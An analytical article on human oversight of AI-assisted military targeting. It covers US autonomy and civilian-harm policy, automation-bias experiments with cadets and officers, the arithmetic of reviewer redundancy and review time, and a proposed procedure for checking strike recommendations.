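The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, reissued in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of human judgment that applies to every situation.

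The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably does not cover software that merely recommends a target, although it may cover the missile that hits it. The Pentagon told NOTUS that under the directive a human has always been in the loop. But the directive does not require a person to approve each attack, since its wording calls for appropriate judgment.

American policy moved towards greater autonomy in April 2026, when the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes people initiating actions in current systems and envisages AI initiating them in future systems while people monitor it. It also says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. If AI could initiate attacks in this way, an attack might go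 ahead even if the reviewer ran out of time to assess it.

The same document has new material on reducing civilian harm. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, as the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth. His office said the Pentagon had 90 days to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In July, Just Security described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

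Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would put the requirement for appropriate human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft sections cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they could apply to decision-support systems that the directive leaves out.

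### US policy on civilian harm

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 3000.17 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) sets out who must do what to reduce and respond to civilian harm. It was apparently still in force in June 2026, when the Pentagon memorandum *DTM-26-001* (Department of War, 2026) listed it as a reference.

The Pentagon has cut many of the staff who put the instruction into practice. In May the DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated the action plan that the instruction builds on. The evaluation found that the Pentagon had not fully implemented any required measure, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Just Security reports that the evaluation also documents requests from the Pentagon's policy office and the Army secretary to abolish the department's civilian protection centre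 and rescind the instruction.

Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the centre until the Pentagon pushed him out, told The Intercept (2026) that the centre now had little or no influence on operations. He may hold a grievance, but his account is consistent with the evaluation. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported in August that the backlash might lead to the program being partially restored. Until then, a reviewer may have a formal duty to consider civilians but few specialists to ask about who lives near the target.

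### Experiments on accepting and rejecting AI advice

Automation bias leads reviewers to approve bad recommendations. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is sound, and it can also kill civilians. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

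#### The aircraft task

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice when identifying aircraft. Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

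In the nine-country study, people were more likely to change their answers when the adviser was said to be well tested. Automation bias also varied with people's knowledge of AI. Those who knew a little were prone to trust it too much, while those who knew the most were better at judging when to rely on it.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the picture.

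| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong, adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second row is the most relevant to a reviewer facing a bad recommendation, and its rates are about twice those in the first row. The adjustment accounts for differences in practice scores and AI background, but not for the three years between the surveys, so the comparison cannot prove that military training made the cadets more careful.

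The last row probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in four ninths of them, which would give about 524 trials with advice. The cadets' column is based on 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

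The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whether it was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, but the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy in the experiment. A vendor's unsupported claim about testing might influence officers in the same way.

#### Experiments with serving personnel

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 people. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if they expected high civilian harm. More detailed information removed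 the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study.

The result is evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine. But an officer could trust human analysts more than software and still approve too many targets from both. Extra detail can also mislead if it comes from the same faulty record as the recommendation. An army would need to know whether the detail helped people reject bad targets, not only whether it made them more comfortable with AI.

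In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical options whose features vary. He found that the officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. He did not measure how often they accepted wrong advice.

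Lushenko (2023) reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers could approve systems they did not trust. A commander therefore cannot assume that a sceptical reviewer will refuse a doubtful target.

### What laboratory tasks can show about strikes

Experiments can show how a particular change, such as a new description of the software, affects people's decisions, but not what share of bad targets real reviewers would catch.

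In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong about half the time. If only one recommendation in ten is wrong, a reviewer may become less careful after approving nine good ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. As software improves, reviewers could therefore become less likely to catch the remaining errors.

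The participants also had a picture to compare with the advice. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their measure of automation bias because part of the aircraft was hidden and participants could not verify the answer. A reviewer who sees only a target file is closer to the position of participants in the harder rounds, since the file may contain no information independent of the recommendation.

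The task did not test whether people notice something the software fails to mention, such as a school next to a depot. No lives depended on the answers, either. Real danger might make reviewers more careful, but exhaustion and a commander's demand for targets might make them less careful. Researchers would need to test these pressures with longer shifts, teams and realistic files.

### When more reviewers help

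Suppose a list contains 100 wrong targets and three reviewers each catch 70% of them. If their misses are independent, about 3 wrong targets will get past all three reviewers (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%). If the reviewers all rely on the same faulty record and miss the same errors, 30 will get through, as many as with a single reviewer.

Most teams will fall between these cases. For example, if 20% of the errors are invisible in the shared record and each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the rest, each reviewer catches 70% of all errors.

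| Number of reviewers | Errors missed if misses are independent | Errors missed if 20% are invisible | Errors missed if all make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% | 30% |

If some errors can't be detected from the file, a second reviewer helps but a fifth adds almost nothing. The army would do better to give one reviewer a source outside the file, such as a recent image. Reviewers should record their answers before they see one another's, as in blind double labelling.

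Reviewers can become less careful when they expect someone else to catch a mistake. If each catches only 50% of mistakes, three independent reviewers will miss 12.5%. Adding reviewers may also cause more valid targets to be rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of valid targets and any one of them can block a strike, three reviewers will block about 14%. An army could send disputed cases to a fourth person for investigation, but it should not let two approvals override a specific, unanswered doubt.

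### How many minutes each target gets

Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day for four days provide 800 hours of work. For 1,000 targets, that is 48 minutes per target, or 16 minutes for each of three checks. For 2,000 targets, roughly the number reported for the first 96 hours of the Iran war, the same team would have eight minutes per check. That is still far more than the 20 seconds per target that an Israeli officer reported for targets marked by Lavender.

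These figures include no time for meals, meetings or waiting for a drone, and they allow the same review time for every target. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are air-defence sites with fresh imagery and need only 15 minutes each for all the checks, reviewers can spend three hours on each of the other 200, or an hour per check.

This works only if the army sorts the targets correctly. If it sorts them by the building type in the database, a school wrongly recorded as a military building could end up in the quick group, as might have happened with the school in Minab. The age and quality of the evidence are better guides. A building that nobody has identified from a recent image should get the longer review, however the database classifies it.

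### What the reviewer should do

American policy calls for human judgment but doesn't describe each step. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, offers five draft procedures for units without formal guidance. The sequence below applies the checks from earlier sections to the farmhouse.

1. Find the original report and the date of the sighting. In this case, that means listening to the recording of the call. If the reviewer cannot open the original report, she should treat the sighting as undated.
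2. Ask what the people behind the report stand to gain. Here, court records might reveal the dispute over the field. The reviewer should also ask whether the unit proposing the strike needs another target to meet a quota.
3. Find one independent line of evidence for the disputed claim. Neither the militia's request nor the covered pickup qualifies. Wolf distinguishes re-examining the software's data from adding a feature it has not used. Here, a recent observation of what is in the boxes would be much better than another look at the summary.
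4. Look for signs that the recommendation is wrong. The reviewer should decide in advance what would change her mind, such as children in the yard or a farmer loading tools into the same boxes. At Kunduz, the low pass that the pilots suggested might have revealed villagers.
5. Record the remaining doubt in the target entry's field for unresolved objections, where the next reader will see it.
6. Approve, defer or refuse. She should defer if a particular observation could settle the matter, and refuse if the evidence is too weak and nobody can improve it. A refusal should include a reason and prompt a correction to the database.

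On this evidence, the reviewer should at least defer the strike. She might need more than 16 minutes to decide, since reading the file and listening to the call would take about 20, not counting any search for the lawsuit.

A targeting interface could hide the software's ranking until the reviewer has recorded her own judgment. All participants in the aircraft task answered before receiving advice, so the experiment does not show whether doing so made them more careful. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs that encourage people to verify an output independently. The same research found that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

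The reviewer also needs the authority to reject a recommendation. If her commander rates her by the number of targets she approves, she too has a stake in approving them.

### Whether there is time for such a review

This review can be too slow when troops are under fire or a missile launcher is about to move. There may only be time for a radio call and a quick look at live video. Slowness is a much weaker objection when the target is a building that has been in a target database for years, because staff can do most of the work before a war starts and check for changes shortly before the strike.

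Supporters of AI say it can give people more time for this review. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, "in a perfect world", people could leave technical detail to the software and spend more time on matters such as legal compliance. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that software may instead produce recommendations faster than people can question them, turning judgment into a procedure.

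Commanders can use the time AI saves to review each target more carefully or to process more targets. Suppose staff used to spend four hours preparing each target, and AI cuts this to ten minutes. For 100 targets, that saves about 383 hours, enough to review each one for nearly four hours. But if commanders use the original 400 hours to process as many targets as possible, taking ten minutes to prepare each one and only ten minutes to review it, they will process 1,200 targets.

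When AI does save labor, an army can also respond by shrinking its teams. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If an army kept 200 of those people as reviewers, each working ten hours a day for four days, they could spend eight person-hours on each of 1,000 targets. The comparison is generous, because many of the original staff may have lacked the skills to review targets. But it suggests that the number of reviewers is partly the army's choice and not only a result of the speed of war.

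Neither side of this argument has published figures on how many errors reviewers catch at different speeds. An army could measure this in exercises by adding files with known errors to a realistic target list and giving separate teams 48, 16 or 8 minutes per target. Some of the errors should be visible only in the original report or a new image. If the teams with less time approve more of the files with errors, commanders would have evidence for limiting how many targets each reviewer receives in a day.
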